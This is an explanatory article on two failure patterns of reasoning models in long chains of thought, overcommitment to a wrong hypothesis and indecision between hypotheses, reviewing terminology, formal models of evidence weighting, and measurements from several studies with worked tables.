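# Overcommitment and indecision in long machine reasoning

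## What the two failures are and why their names confuse

A reasoning model is a language model given extra training to write out long reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 made the type widely known. The written reasoning, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, can run to tens of thousands of words on a hard problem. Long traces help with mathematics, science and programming, but they also allow faults that a one-line answer does not. A model may settle early on a wrong idea and build everything else on it, or it may move from idea to idea and finish none of them. Researchers have described both patterns since early 2025, but under names that overlap and sometimes contradict one another, and they have not settled whether the patterns are separate faults.

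### How a trace comes about

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position *t* it computes a score *z* for every token *v* in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(x_t = v \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{\exp(z_{t,v})}{\sum_{v'} \exp(z_{t,v'})}$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the question and all the reasoning so far. The software draws one token from this distribution, appends it and computes the distribution again. It never deletes earlier tokens. If a model writes that its third step was wrong, both the step and the retraction stay in the input, so an early mistake continues to affect the probabilities of later tokens.

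Phrasing habits carry forward in the same way. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) took 100 traces from a small model in which the word "wait" never occurred and inserted it once. The probability of another "wait" rose about a hundredfold over the next twenty positions. That probability was presumably very low to begin with, so the result doesn't mean that second-guessing rose a hundredfold. Still, it shows that a model's dependence on earlier text, which can make a mistake persist, can also start a run of doubts.

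Checking and backtracking entered these traces largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces attempts and training adjusts it towards those that score well. In the best-known account, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the training program sampled 16 attempts at each question and rewarded a correct final answer in the required format. It then compared each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group,

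$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)},$$

and made the tokens of above-average attempts more likely and those of below-average attempts less so. Nobody rewarded checking as such. Yet as accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, the traces grew longer, took in verification and alternative approaches, and at one stage showed a sudden jump in the word "wait".

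*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) proves that rewarding correct answers can teach a model to back out of dead ends, in a toy case where reasoning is a walk through a graph. The graph has *W* branches, each with *K* stages, and *L* parallel edges cross each stage. A model trained only to imitate perfect solutions has seen no examples of dead ends. When it tries to leave one, it chooses exits more or less at random, and at every stage *L* of the *L* + 1 exits lead back in. Its expected search time grows as $W L^K$. A model trained on outcome reward, with a penalty for length, learns to go straight back out, and its expected search time grows as $WK$. With five edges and ten stages, these growth rates give roughly ten million for each branch in the first case and ten in the second. Real models already have some tendency to verify and backtrack before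 reinforcement learning, and *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) reports that this tendency helps determine how much the training improves them.

A weakness of this kind of reward, as Ding and colleagues point out, is that every token in an attempt gets the same credit. A needless fifth check in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem, and a sensible change of approach in a failed attempt gets as much blame as the error. The training can teach a model that checking and switching help on average, but much less about when they help.

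### One bug, two failures

Suppose a shop's daily sales report leaves out some orders and a model has to find the bug. The cause is a time-zone conversion that moves late-evening orders to the next day's report.

In one imagined trace, the model starts from the idea that the database query drops repeat customers. It prints the query's output, which contains all the missing orders, and this rules the idea out. But the model attributes the result to stale test data, rewrites the query twice, confirms that each version runs, and reports the bug as fixed.

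In another imagined trace, the model starts with the time zone and correctly notes that every missing order dates from after ten at night. Before checking the time zone conversion, it writes "alternatively" and turns to a caching fault, then rounding, then a possible collision between two processes. It returns to the time zone for a couple of lines, then moves on to file permissions. When its budget runs out, it names the cache as the cause, although it found nothing that counted against the time zone.

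A model's *hypothesis* is the answer, approach or reading of the problem it is currently working from, and a *switch* is a change of hypothesis. *Overcommitment* means keeping a wrong hypothesis when the available evidence or checks should overturn it. *Indecision* means repeatedly dropping hypotheses without good reason, so that the model follows none of them through or loses a correct one.

Both definitions depend on evidence. A model that stays with the time zone idea through ten tedious checks has good reason to persist, just as one that drops the query idea after seeing the output has good reason to switch. Five such switches in a row are ordinary debugging. Researchers therefore need someone to judge what the evidence warranted, usually already knowing the right answer. Debugging at least provides new evidence from outside, such as a log or an error message, whereas in a mathematics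 problem the only evidence is the question itself and whatever checks the model could have run.

Some studies avoid the judgement by counting something simpler. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a catalogue of the errors that language models make when diagnosing faults in cloud systems, has an entry for "anchoring / premature commitment". Its example is a model that settles on high memory usage and never considers the network or the disk, despite relevant alerts. Annotators apply the label when the model offers fewer than two reasonable alternatives and goes straight to a definitive cause. This rule is easy to apply, but it measures how narrow the search was. A model that listed three causes and then kept the wrong one even though the logs contradicted it would not get the label.

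Two other sources of wrong answers should be kept separate from both failures. The first is the calculation slip, which involves no attachment to an idea and can be fixed by rechecking the line. In *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) define a wrong commitment as an assumption or leap that restricts the rest of the trace, and they exclude minor arithmetic slips. Slips also seem to be a small part of the problem. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) sorted 4,842 traces in which a model reached the right answer and then lost it. Calculation errors accounted for only a small fraction, and faulty logic and misread images were the main causes.

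The other source is missing knowledge. If the model lacks some fact about how the shop's software stores times, it won't find the bug by sticking with one idea or by switching between several, and it wanders because it doesn't know enough. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts an abandoned idea against a model only if that idea could have led to the right answer. Failures from missing knowledge may also look different from failures of reasoning. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to sort 8,230 responses from a model that reasons about images. Failures of perception and knowledge came early, in traces about as long as the correct ones, while failures of reasoning came late, in much longer traces. The sorting relied on a single AI judge.

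### Three terms with conflicting uses

Wang and colleagues introduced the term "underthinking" in January 2025 for something close to indecision, the habit of leaving promising ideas before exploring them. The word suggests brevity, but the wrong answers in their study used 225% more tokens on average than the right ones. Other papers use the word more literally, to mean too little reasoning. For Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, a model underthinks when its response is shorter than a hard problem requires. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) applies the word to abnormally short or skipped reasoning. The underthinking section of *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) also tests models that do no separate reasoning, such as GPT-4o, which got 9.8% of the answers right and has no reasoning trace in which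 it could switch ideas too often.

"Overthinking" first referred to wasted reasoning. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows a model answering that sum with 13 solutions in 901 tokens, although the first solution, 39 tokens long, was already correct. Across the paper's mathematics tests, the first solution was correct in more than 92% of the responses that contained a correct answer. The word was then also applied to agents, models that act over many steps and see the results of their actions. For agents, it means reasoning in place of acting, which leads to worse results as well as added expense. *The Danger of Overthinking* (2025) found that agents with higher overthinking scores resolved fewer software issues.

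Caldarella and colleagues distinguished two kinds of overthinking by cutting each trace after every step and making the model answer at once, which gives a *forced answer*. If a forced answer is right and the full trace also ends right, they call the extra reasoning "verbose" overthinking. If the forced answer is right but the full trace ends wrong, they call it "harmful", and the change from a correct answer to a wrong one is a *negative flip*. Stopping early cut verbose overthinking by up to half but did not mitigate the harmful kind. But harmful overthinking is not the same as indecision. A model that reaches the right answer, leaves it once for a wrong one and then keeps the wrong one against all evidence has made a negative flip and is also overcommitted.

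The two terms overlap in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026). It counts redundant checking, needless backtracking, and producing many ideas without exploring any as forms of overthinking. For the last of these, it cites the paper that introduced the term "underthinking".

"Thinking trap" has two nearly opposite meanings. In June 2025, Ding and colleagues used it for a deadlock of excessive self-reflection, such as when a model reaches a correct result but keeps verifying it until it hits the token limit. In January 2026, Chen and colleagues used it for cases where a model commits to something wrong early on, then builds on the mistake when it checks its work instead of correcting it. To fix the first problem, Ding and colleagues train the model to write fewer words like "wait". To fix the second, Chen and colleagues cut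 the trace before the error and restart it. Training a model to write fewer of those words could well make matters worse if it already fails to question its opening assumption.

### Why length does not separate them

Wrong answers tend to be long, whatever the cause. On the MATH benchmark, Su and colleagues found that two small models averaged more than 6,000 tokens on wrong answers and fewer than 3,000 on right ones. Indecision easily makes an answer long, because each new hypothesis adds text. Overcommitment can too, since a model can keep elaborating and rechecking an idea it never abandons.

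*Concise-9B* (Lorup, 2026) forced Qwen3.5-9B, an openly available model, to answer every 2,048 tokens and located the *commitment point*, after which the answer no longer changes. On a set of hard problems, 54% of the reasoning tokens came after that point, and on a broader set, 64% did. A trace that looks like a long search may therefore have stopped changing its answer quite early. These figures do not measure overcommitment, because most of those traces ended in a correct answer.

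A single model can also show both patterns in long reasoning. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, often found the solution to small puzzles early, then went on exploring wrong solutions. On the largest puzzles, it often fixated on an early wrong solution and used up the rest of its token budget.

### Four rival answers

Overcommitment and indecision may be distinct kinds of failure, with different causes. A model could then have both, and fixing one would not fix the other. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) provides measures that could support this view. It tracks the probability $p(a)$ of each possible answer *a* as the trace proceeds, and scores exploration, revision, motion and commitment separately. Exploration, for example, is the effective number of answers still in contention, $\exp(-\sum_a p(a)\log p(a))$, which is 2 when two answers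 are equally likely and 1 when a single answer is certain. To show that the failures are distinct, however, the scores would have to vary independently across real traces, not just be defined separately.

Another view places both failures on a single scale, the readiness to give up the current hypothesis, with overcommitment at the low end and indecision at the high end. Pushing a model away from one failure should then push it towards the other. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) lists "historical inertia" and "oscillatory regimes" together under process instability in a taxonomy, but does not measure how they are related. An experiment in *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) is more suggestive. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had to maintain five hypotheses instead of one, its success rose from 4.7% to 19.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 22.6% to 5.0%. Two models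 on opposite sides of the best point on the scale would behave this way. The paper instead explains that extra hypotheses help only a system that can update them and discard the bad ones, which is a separate ability that a position on the scale does not capture.

Alternatively, one failure may account for most of the damage. Chen and colleagues classed 89% of 484 wrong traces as early wrong commitments, whereas Wang and colleagues found at least one correct but abandoned idea in over 70% of the wrong traces they studied. The models and problems differ, so the percentages need not be consistent. But both labels can apply to the same trace if the model abandons a correct idea and then sticks with a wrong one. In that case, the dominant failure depends on which of the two events a study counts.

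The most skeptical answer is that the two failures differ only in wording, and that the same process fixes the answer in both. Hu and colleagues cite work in which reflection mostly confirmed the answer a model already had and rarely changed it. If that is typical, a model that keeps writing "alternatively" may be as committed to its answer as one that never does. A model could also commit to an answer without writing that down. In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, traces openly committed to the wrong hypothesis in only 7.5% of cases. The paper takes this as a sign that the reasoning did harm by diverting attention or by over-analysis. But unwritten commitment would produce the same figure, and reading the traces more closely could not rule it out.

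## Formal models: one scale or two?

A model can be more likely to reach one answer than any other without having written it down, and this should show in how it would finish the trace. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, by Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues, therefore stops a trace at a checkpoint, has the model complete it 16 separate times from there, and counts the final answers. If 12 of the 16 continuations end in the answer 18, the estimated probability of 18 at that checkpoint is 0.75. The researchers repeat this every 16 tokens, starting before the first token of reasoning, so a trace of 600 tokens, the longest they allowed, needs 39 checkpoints and 624 continuations.

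### Measuring the path to an answer

Let $p_k(a)$ be the probability of answer *a* at checkpoint *k*, with checkpoints numbered from 0 to *K*, and let $D_k$ be the answer in the lead. The effective number of answers in contention follows from these probabilities by the formula in the previous section. A switch occurs at each checkpoint whose leading answer differs from the one before, so the number of switches is

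$$N_{\text{switch}} = \big|\{\,k \ge 1 : D_k \ne D_{k-1}\,\}\big|.$$

A return is a switch back to an answer that led earlier. Directness compares the distance between the first and last distributions with the total distance travelled:

$$R_{\text{direct}} = \frac{\sum_a |p_K(a) - p_0(a)|}{\sum_{k}\sum_a |p_{k+1}(a) - p_k(a)|}.$$

Commitment time is the fraction of the trace that passes before one answer reaches a threshold probability and stays at or above it to the end. With a threshold of 0.8, this measure is stricter than the commitment point in the previous section, which required only that the leading answer stop changing.

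Suppose a problem has two candidate answers, 12 and 18, where 18 is right, and a trace has five checkpoints. In the first case, the probability of 18 is 0.3 at the first checkpoint and 0.1 at the other four. The answer 12 leads throughout, so there are no switches. Its probability rises from 0.7 to 0.9 in the first of the four steps and stays above 0.8, so the commitment time is 0.25. The probability moves in only one direction, so directness is 1.

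Now suppose the probability of 18 is 0.3, 0.7, 0.3, 0.7, 0.3 at successive checkpoints. The lead changes four times, and three of those changes are returns to an answer that had led before. Neither answer reaches 0.8, so there is no commitment. Directness is 0 because the trace ends where it began. The effective number of answers is 1.84 at every checkpoint, the same as if the probability had stayed at 0.3, so a measure of uncertainty alone would miss the alternation.

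*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* sorts wrong traces into four failure mechanisms. In "never discovered", the right answer never leads. In "escape", it leads at the start but not at the end. In "failed rescue", it starts behind, takes the lead and then loses it. In a "stochastic miss", the right answer leads at the end, but the trace happens to finish on another answer. If both example traces end in 12, the first is "never discovered" and the second is a "failed rescue".

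These categories do not correspond exactly to overcommitment and indecision. A model that switches among five wrong answers also never discovers the right one, and an escape may be a single switch to a wrong answer that the model then sticks to. The categories also leave out whether the model had good reason to switch or stay.

### Early commitment is usually a good sign

The study covered sixteen openly available models and four benchmarks: two of arithmetic word problems, one of school science questions and one of competition algebra. Models with similar accuracy could have very different mixtures of the four failure mechanisms, so accuracy is a poor guide to how a model fails.

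Accurate models tended to settle early. Among the 64 model-benchmark pairs, the top quarter by accuracy averaged 78.8% correct. Their switching rate was 0.68 standard deviations below the benchmark's average, and they committed 0.53 standard deviations earlier. The quarter with the shortest traces averaged 18.6% correct, switched more than average and committed later. Early commitment is therefore not necessarily a fault. But these correlations don't show that making a model commit sooner would help it, because a model that finds a problem easy will favour the right answer from the start.

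Individual models weren't consistent either. About 60% of the variance in switching and 64% of the variance in commitment time lay between traces from the same model on the same benchmark. Some of that comes from differences between questions, and some is probably sampling error. If the true probability of the answer 18 stayed at 0.45 throughout a trace, 18 would still be ahead in the 16 samples at about a quarter of the checkpoints, so the count would include switches that never happened.

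Not all the movement is noise, though. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used 128 continuations per checkpoint on competition mathematics and found sharp drops in the probability of the right answer in 41% of one small reasoning model's successful traces and 18% of a larger model's. A model can therefore follow a wrong line of reasoning for some time and still recover.

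Only one of the sixteen models in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* was trained for long reasoning. The paper's 600-token limit also excludes the long traces in which both failures are supposed to do the most damage.

### A steady forecast can hide a changing answer

Sampling continuations also has a built-in limit as a test for indecision. It yields a forecast of how the trace will end, and Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, prove that the forecast of a correct ending is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present one:

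$$\mathbb{E}[\Phi_{t+1} \mid \mathcal{F}_t] = \Phi_t.$$

Here $\Phi_t$ is the probability that the trace will end correctly, given the reasoning so far, $\mathcal{F}_t$. If traces at 0.7 tended to fall back to 0.3, the continuations sampled at 0.7 would include those falls, and the estimate would be lower than 0.7.

This limits how much the forecast can swing on average. For traces that start at probability *p*, the mean sum of squared changes is at most $p(1-p)$, which is 0.21 when *p* is 0.3. In the alternating example the sum is 0.64. A single trace can exceed the limit, but the average over a model's traces cannot, however indecisive its reasoning. A model may still alternate between 12 and 18 in its working while the forecast stays flat, because the continuations alternate too and a steady 30% of them finish on 18.

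Forced answers can reveal this kind of alternation. Zhou and colleagues show that the probability of a correct forced answer, minus the forecast, equals the accuracy gained by stopping at that point. They also show that the two can differ widely. At 90 points where a small distilled version of R1 had the right answer, they inserted a false correction that named a wrong one. Only 32% of answers forced immediately afterwards were correct. When the model could keep reasoning, 94% of its continuations ended correctly, almost the same as without the insertion.

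Lasting losses of a right answer were uncommon. When reasoning continued from 379 points at which the same model's forced answer was right, accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average, and at 348 of those points all four continuations kept the right answer.

### One setting, two failures

A calculation shows how a single setting could produce both overcommitment and indecision. An idealised reasoner is weighing two hypotheses, and the wrong one starts ahead at odds of 4:1. The reasoner runs independent checks, each of which favours the true hypothesis with probability 2/3 and otherwise favours the false one. By Bayes' rule, each result should shift the odds by a factor of two towards the hypothesis it favours.

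Now let the reasoner misjudge the checks, treating each as worth $2^w$:1 instead of 2:1. After *r* results for the right hypothesis and *s* for the wrong one, the odds in favour of the wrong one are

$$O = 4 \times 2^{-w(r-s)}.$$

The correct weight is *w* = 1. At *w* = 1/4 the reasoner treats each check as worth only 1.19:1, and at *w* = 3 as worth 8:1. The table shows the probability the reasoner assigns to the right hypothesis over one run of nine checks, six of which favour that hypothesis.

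| Check | Favours | Treated as 1.19:1 | Treated as 2:1 | Treated as 8:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | right | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | wrong | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | right | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | right | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 6 | right | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 7 | wrong | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 8 | right | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
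| 9 | right | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.99 |

A reasoner that weights checks correctly comes to favour the right hypothesis at the ninth check. One that underweights them still favours the wrong hypothesis at that point, and will need 27 checks on average to switch, compared with 9 at the correct weight. One that overweights them switches at each of the first five checks and ends up 99% confident when the evidence supports only 67%.

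Raising the same setting makes a reasoner less stubborn but also more likely to turn against a correct hypothesis it initially favored. If the correct hypothesis begins ahead at 4:1, the chance that it ever falls behind is 1 in 512 for the underweighting reasoner, 1 in 8 at the correct weight and 1 in 2 for the overweighting reasoner.

However, overweighting alone doesn't make the switching continue for ever. The reasoner in the table keeps the evidence from every check, so support for the right hypothesis accumulates, and on average the reasoner switches away from that hypothesis only once after first adopting it. For the switching to continue for ever, old evidence must also lose weight. In the extreme case, where only the latest check counts, the leading hypothesis changes at four in every nine checks, however long the reasoning lasts.

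### The stopping rule matters as much

So far the reasoner has had no stopping rule. Suppose it stops either after exactly nine checks or once it is at least 90% confident in one hypothesis. The wrong hypothesis again starts ahead at 4:1.

| Each check treated as | Right after nine checks | Right when 90% confident | Average checks to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.19:1 | 3% | 97% | 61 |
| 2:1 | 65% | 75% | 12 |
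| 8:1 | 86% | 57% | 2 |

The ranking reverses when the reasoners stop at a set level of confidence instead of after a fixed budget. The underweighting reasoner, which almost never recovers from its bad start on a fixed budget, becomes the most accurate of the three, though also by far the slowest. The overweighting reasoner, which switched freely in the previous table, now tends to settle too soon. If its first check favours the wrong hypothesis, its confidence in that hypothesis jumps from 80% to 97% and it stops. Overweighting evidence therefore looks like indecision in a reasoner that keeps going and like overcommitment in one that stops when it reaches a set level of confidence.

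The nine-check column favours overreaction because the starting belief in the example is always wrong. If starting odds of 4:1 were accurate, the leading hypothesis would be right four times in five. Over all such cases, the reasoner with the correct weight would be right 90% of the time after nine checks, compared with 86% for the overweighting reasoner and 81% for the underweighting one.

Predicting which failure will occur therefore requires at least two settings, although an observer might see only one. *Why Conclusions Diverge from the Same Observations* (Takahashi, 2026) makes a similar suggestion about disagreements between people. It separates how many alternatives a person keeps open from how large a change must be before the person acts on it. It proposes that limited time and the need to coordinate tie the two into a single axis from order to freedom. The proposal is untested,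 but it describes how two settings could look like one scale.

### Real models have no single weight for evidence

Language models don't treat all evidence alike, although the calculation assumed that a reasoner does. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with coin tosses. After *k* heads in *n* tosses, an ideal observer with no prior preference assigns a probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$ to heads on the next toss. One head in two tosses and twenty in forty both give 0.5, but one more head raises the first estimate to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51. A stated probability therefore doesn't show how much new evidence will change it.

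The researchers gave nine models 64 tosses and used the models' reactions to further tosses to work out how many new observations the old evidence was worth to them. The correct figure was 64. When the prompt listed the tosses one by one, the figure ranged from 20 to 53 across the models. When the prompt gave only the totals, it ranged from 9 to 151. When a reasoning step first wrote out the totals, it ranged from 58 to 67 for either format. How firmly a model holds a belief thus depends on how the evidence is written down, and reasoning can correct for that.

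Models tend to overreact to real scientific data. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 16 experimental results bearing on a biological hypothesis. They compared each shift in the model's log-odds with the shift that the results justified. A slope of 1 means the updates are the right size, and the reasoner that treats 2:1 checks as 8:1 would have a slope of 1/3. Every model had a slope below 1. Qwen3 answering without reasoning had a slope of 0.13, a version of Qwen3 trained to state accurate probabilities had a slope of 0.89, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol fell in between.

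Yet when models work from their own reasoning, the bias seems to run the other way. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had an AI judge rate how strongly a model favoured a claim at successive points in its reasoning, then fitted

$$\Delta b = \beta_0 + \beta_1 b_{\text{prior}} + \varepsilon,$$

where $b_{\text{prior}}$ is the earlier belief and $\Delta b$ the change. An ideal reasoner's updates are unpredictable from its earlier belief, so $\beta_1$ should be zero. It was positive in 51 of 54 chain-of-thought set-ups, which means that beliefs tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. Zhou and colleagues' proof does not rule this out, because it concerns sampled outcomes, while the judge rated beliefs expressed in the text.

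The two studies used different models and tasks, so the contrast is only suggestive. Still, a model could easily give too much weight both to a new experimental result and to its own arguments. It would then be at both ends of the supposed scale, depending on where the evidence came from.

### Changing more often or changing more wisely

Another family of models ignores evidence and tracks only whether answers are right. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkovScale*, treat repeated revision as a process with two rates: *a*, the chance that a round of revision turns a right answer wrong, and *b*, the chance that it turns a wrong answer right. If the rates stay constant, accuracy after *i* rounds is

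$$p_i = L + (1-a-b)^i\,(p_0 - L), \qquad L = \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

Overcommitment shows up as a low *b* and indecision as a high *a*. Doubling both rates leaves the long-run accuracy *L* unchanged and affects only how quickly accuracy reaches that level. A higher ratio of *b* to *a* raises *L*. A model may raise that ratio by getting better at telling which answers need changing, or just by changing fewer answers, if that cuts *a* by a larger factor than *b*.

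*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) separates the ability to tell cases apart from the readiness to act, using signal-detection theory, which psychologists developed to study decisions under uncertainty. Sensitivity, *d′*, measures how well someone distinguishes cases that call for action from those that don't. The criterion, *c*, measures how much evidence it takes to make them act. If *H* is the rate of acting when one should, *F* the rate of acting when one shouldn't, and *z* the inverse of the normal distribution function, then

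$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked a small Llama 3 model to reconsider its answers under three prompts and averaged the results over three benchmarks. The last three columns below are calculated from those averages using the formulas above, counting a wrong answer corrected as a hit and a right answer changed to a wrong one as a false alarm.

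| Prompt | Right answers kept | Wrong answers fixed | *d′* | *c* | Long-run accuracy *L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again | 90.9% | 29.3% | 0.79 | 0.94 | 76% |
| Urge confidence | 96.2% | 14.6% | 0.72 | 1.41 | 79% |
| Urge criticism | 67.8% | 48.7% | 0.43 | 0.25 | 60% |

The prompts mostly moved the criterion. Urging confidence made models more likely to keep their answers, whether right or wrong, and urging criticism made them less likely to, as the single-scale view predicts. Neither prompt improved sensitivity, although urging confidence raised *L* slightly because it cut *a* by 58% and *b* by only 50%. But Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on examples that began with a right or wrong answer and ended with the right one. Those models became better at both keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones, which a shift along a single scale can't explain.

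The calculated columns are rough because they ignore changes from one wrong answer to another and assume that every problem has the same rates, though in Zhou and colleagues' data, ten of 367 problems produced 40% of the traces that lost a right answer. The prompts also asked 2024 models to review finished answers, and changing an answer on review may differ from switching in the middle of a long trace.

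### When the right hypothesis is missing

All these formal models assume that the right answer is already among the candidates. If the true answer is 24 and a reasoning model has considered only 12 and 18, weighing the evidence between those two will not produce it. The reasoning model has to search for new hypotheses, which takes time.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, calculate when the search is worth its cost. Their learner predicts labels at 16 ordered positions, using simple rules of the form "every label from here upwards is 1". Occasional labels don't fit. A misfit may be noise, an exception at one position, or a sign that the true rule belongs to a richer set, in which the labels are 1 only within an interval. In a simplified version of the choice, switching to the richer set now is worth

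$$H\,[\,p\Delta - (1-p)\delta\,] - c_E$$

more than never switching. Here *H* is the number of predictions left, *p* the probability that the richer set is needed, Δ the loss per prediction from lacking it when it is needed, δ the loss from having it when it isn't, and $c_E$ the price of the switch.

The evidence affects only *p*, so the same evidence can justify different decisions. In one example, the richer set has a 71% chance of being needed. As the penalty for switching to it rises, the best action changes from switching, to waiting for another observation, to recording a single exception. Waiting is useful only if the competing explanations predict different labels for the next observation. Similarly, when a model keeps rechecking its work, a check that every remaining hypothesis would pass doesn't help it choose between them.

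Pretrained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters handled this choice badly. When switching was best, their predictions had already moved towards the richer rule in 53% to 65% of cases, but their decisions about whether to switch did not vary with the history. When the prompt stated the gain from switching, most responded to it but did not respond to the penalty or the number of predictions left. Three models that could reason before deciding weighed all these factors in roughly the right proportions. But the only one to finish its reasoning when given the history alone still failed to estimate the gain. In these small models, at least, detecting that the current hypotheses fit badly was a separate ability from deciding to look for better ones.

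## Counting changes of direction in the written reasoning

Counting changes of direction in the text requires only the trace itself, while following a model's leading answer through a single trace can take hundreds of continuations. Much of the early work on indecision relied on such counts. Researchers split the trace at words such as "alternatively" into "thoughts", stretches of text that each pursue one approach. Some also ask a second language model, the judge, whether each such word marks a real change of approach or only a habit of style. Researchers then count each boundary between thoughts as a switch and compare the number of switches in right and wrong answers.

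### The first underthinking study

Later studies followed a method that Wang and colleagues introduced in January 2025. They read traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, and collected the phrases it used when it changed approach. They then used Llama-3.3-70B to search every response for such phrases and keep those that marked a genuine change. The team studied QwQ and two versions of DeepSeek's R1 on three tests: MATH-500, a set of 500 school competition problems; GPQA Diamond, 198 graduate-level science questions; and AIME, a harder American mathematics competition.

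Wrong answers contained 418% more switches than right ones, but they were also 225% longer, which explains part of the excess. They had 5.18 times as many switches in 3.25 times the length, so the rate per token was about 1.6 times as high. A model usually stops once it has an answer it accepts, so a problem it can't solve will produce a long trace full of abandoned approaches, whether or not abandoning them did any harm.

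To separate indecision from missing knowledge, the researchers tested whether each abandoned thought could have led to the right answer. Two models distilled from R1 received the problem, the thought and the correct answer, tried to follow the thought through, and rated their confidence out of 2. A thought counted as correct if either model gave a 2. By this measure, over 70% of wrong answers contained at least one correct thought, often an early one.

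Some of that figure may well come from the judges' mistakes. In a check on 90 thoughts of known correctness, the judges accepted 82.9% of the correct ones but also 18.2% of the incorrect ones. If such mistakes were independent, the judges would have a $1 - 0.818^6 \approx 70\%$ chance of accepting at least one thought in a response made up of six wrong ones. Mistakes within one response are probably correlated, which lowers the chance, but responses could contain far more than six thoughts, which raises it.

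The paper's main example has 25 thoughts. QwQ began by recognising that two equations resembled ellipses and setting them equal, which would have worked. It then left this idea, tried others, and finally guessed. The *underthinking score* measures how much of a wrong response comes after its first correct thought:

$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \frac{n_i - c_i}{n_i}$$

Here *N* is the number of wrong responses, $n_i$ the length of response *i* in tokens, and $c_i$ the number of tokens up to the end of its first correct thought. If a response has no correct thought, $c_i = n_i$ and it adds nothing to the score. In the ellipse example, the correct thought ended at token 411 of 7,681, so 7,270 tokens came after it, giving 7,270/7,681 = 0.946.

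The score measures how early a model had a usable idea that it failed to use. Despite its name, it doesn't count switches, so overcommitment and indecision can produce the same score. If QwQ had dropped the ellipses, taken up a single wrong idea and defended it for the remaining 7,270 tokens, its score would still be 0.946, although most of the trace would be overcommitment.

### A penalty on switch words

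Wang and colleagues also tried to reduce switching directly. While the model writes, their method lowers the score of each switch word during the first stretch of every thought:

$$\hat{z}_{t,v} = z_{t,v} - \alpha \quad \text{if } v \in \hat{V} \text{ and } t < \Psi + \beta$$

$\hat{V}$ is the set of switch words, and Ψ is the position where the current thought began. The researchers settled on α = 3 and β = 600, which divides the odds of writing "alternatively" by about 20 for the first 600 tokens of each thought. The model needs no retraining.

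| Model and test | Accuracy | With penalty | Switch words per response | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, hardest level of MATH-500 | 83.1% | 83.7% | 12.6 | 5.7 |
| QwQ, GPQA Diamond | 57.6% | 59.1% | 21.1 | 7.3 |
| QwQ, AIME 2024 | 38.3% | 44.1% | 16.1 | 13.9 |
| Distilled R1 (32B), AIME 2024 | 61.4% | 64.1% | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| R1, AIME 2024 | 73.8% | 74.8% | 13.8 | 5.7 |

Accuracy rose in all five cases. This is better evidence that some switches do harm than comparing right and wrong answers, because the researchers changed the switching and kept the problems the same. But larger drops in switch words didn't always bring larger gains. QwQ gained most on AIME, where its switch words fell by only 14%, while R1 used 59% fewer switch words and gained one point. The team had tuned the penalty with QwQ on earlier AIME problems, which may explain part of the larger gain, and AIME 2024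 has only 30 problems. Simply telling R1 to finish every idea didn't help, and its accuracy slipped to 72.4%.

### Right answers lost to longer reasoning

A negative flip, in which a model has the right answer and then gives a wrong one, is easier to identify than a harmful switch because nobody has to judge whether an abandoned idea was promising. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, looked for negative flips on 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. They gave two open models budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens in steps of 500. If a model tried to stop early, they appended "Wait" to make it continue, and when the budget ran out they made it answer. A flip occurs when the answer changes between right and wrong from one budget to the next.

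| Token budget | 500 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-32B | 28.2% | 37.8% | 46.5% | 50.2% | 53.8% | 55.8% | 54.9% |
| s1-32B | 24.8% | 33.2% | 41.8% | 44.5% | 47.1% | 47.6% | 45.8% |

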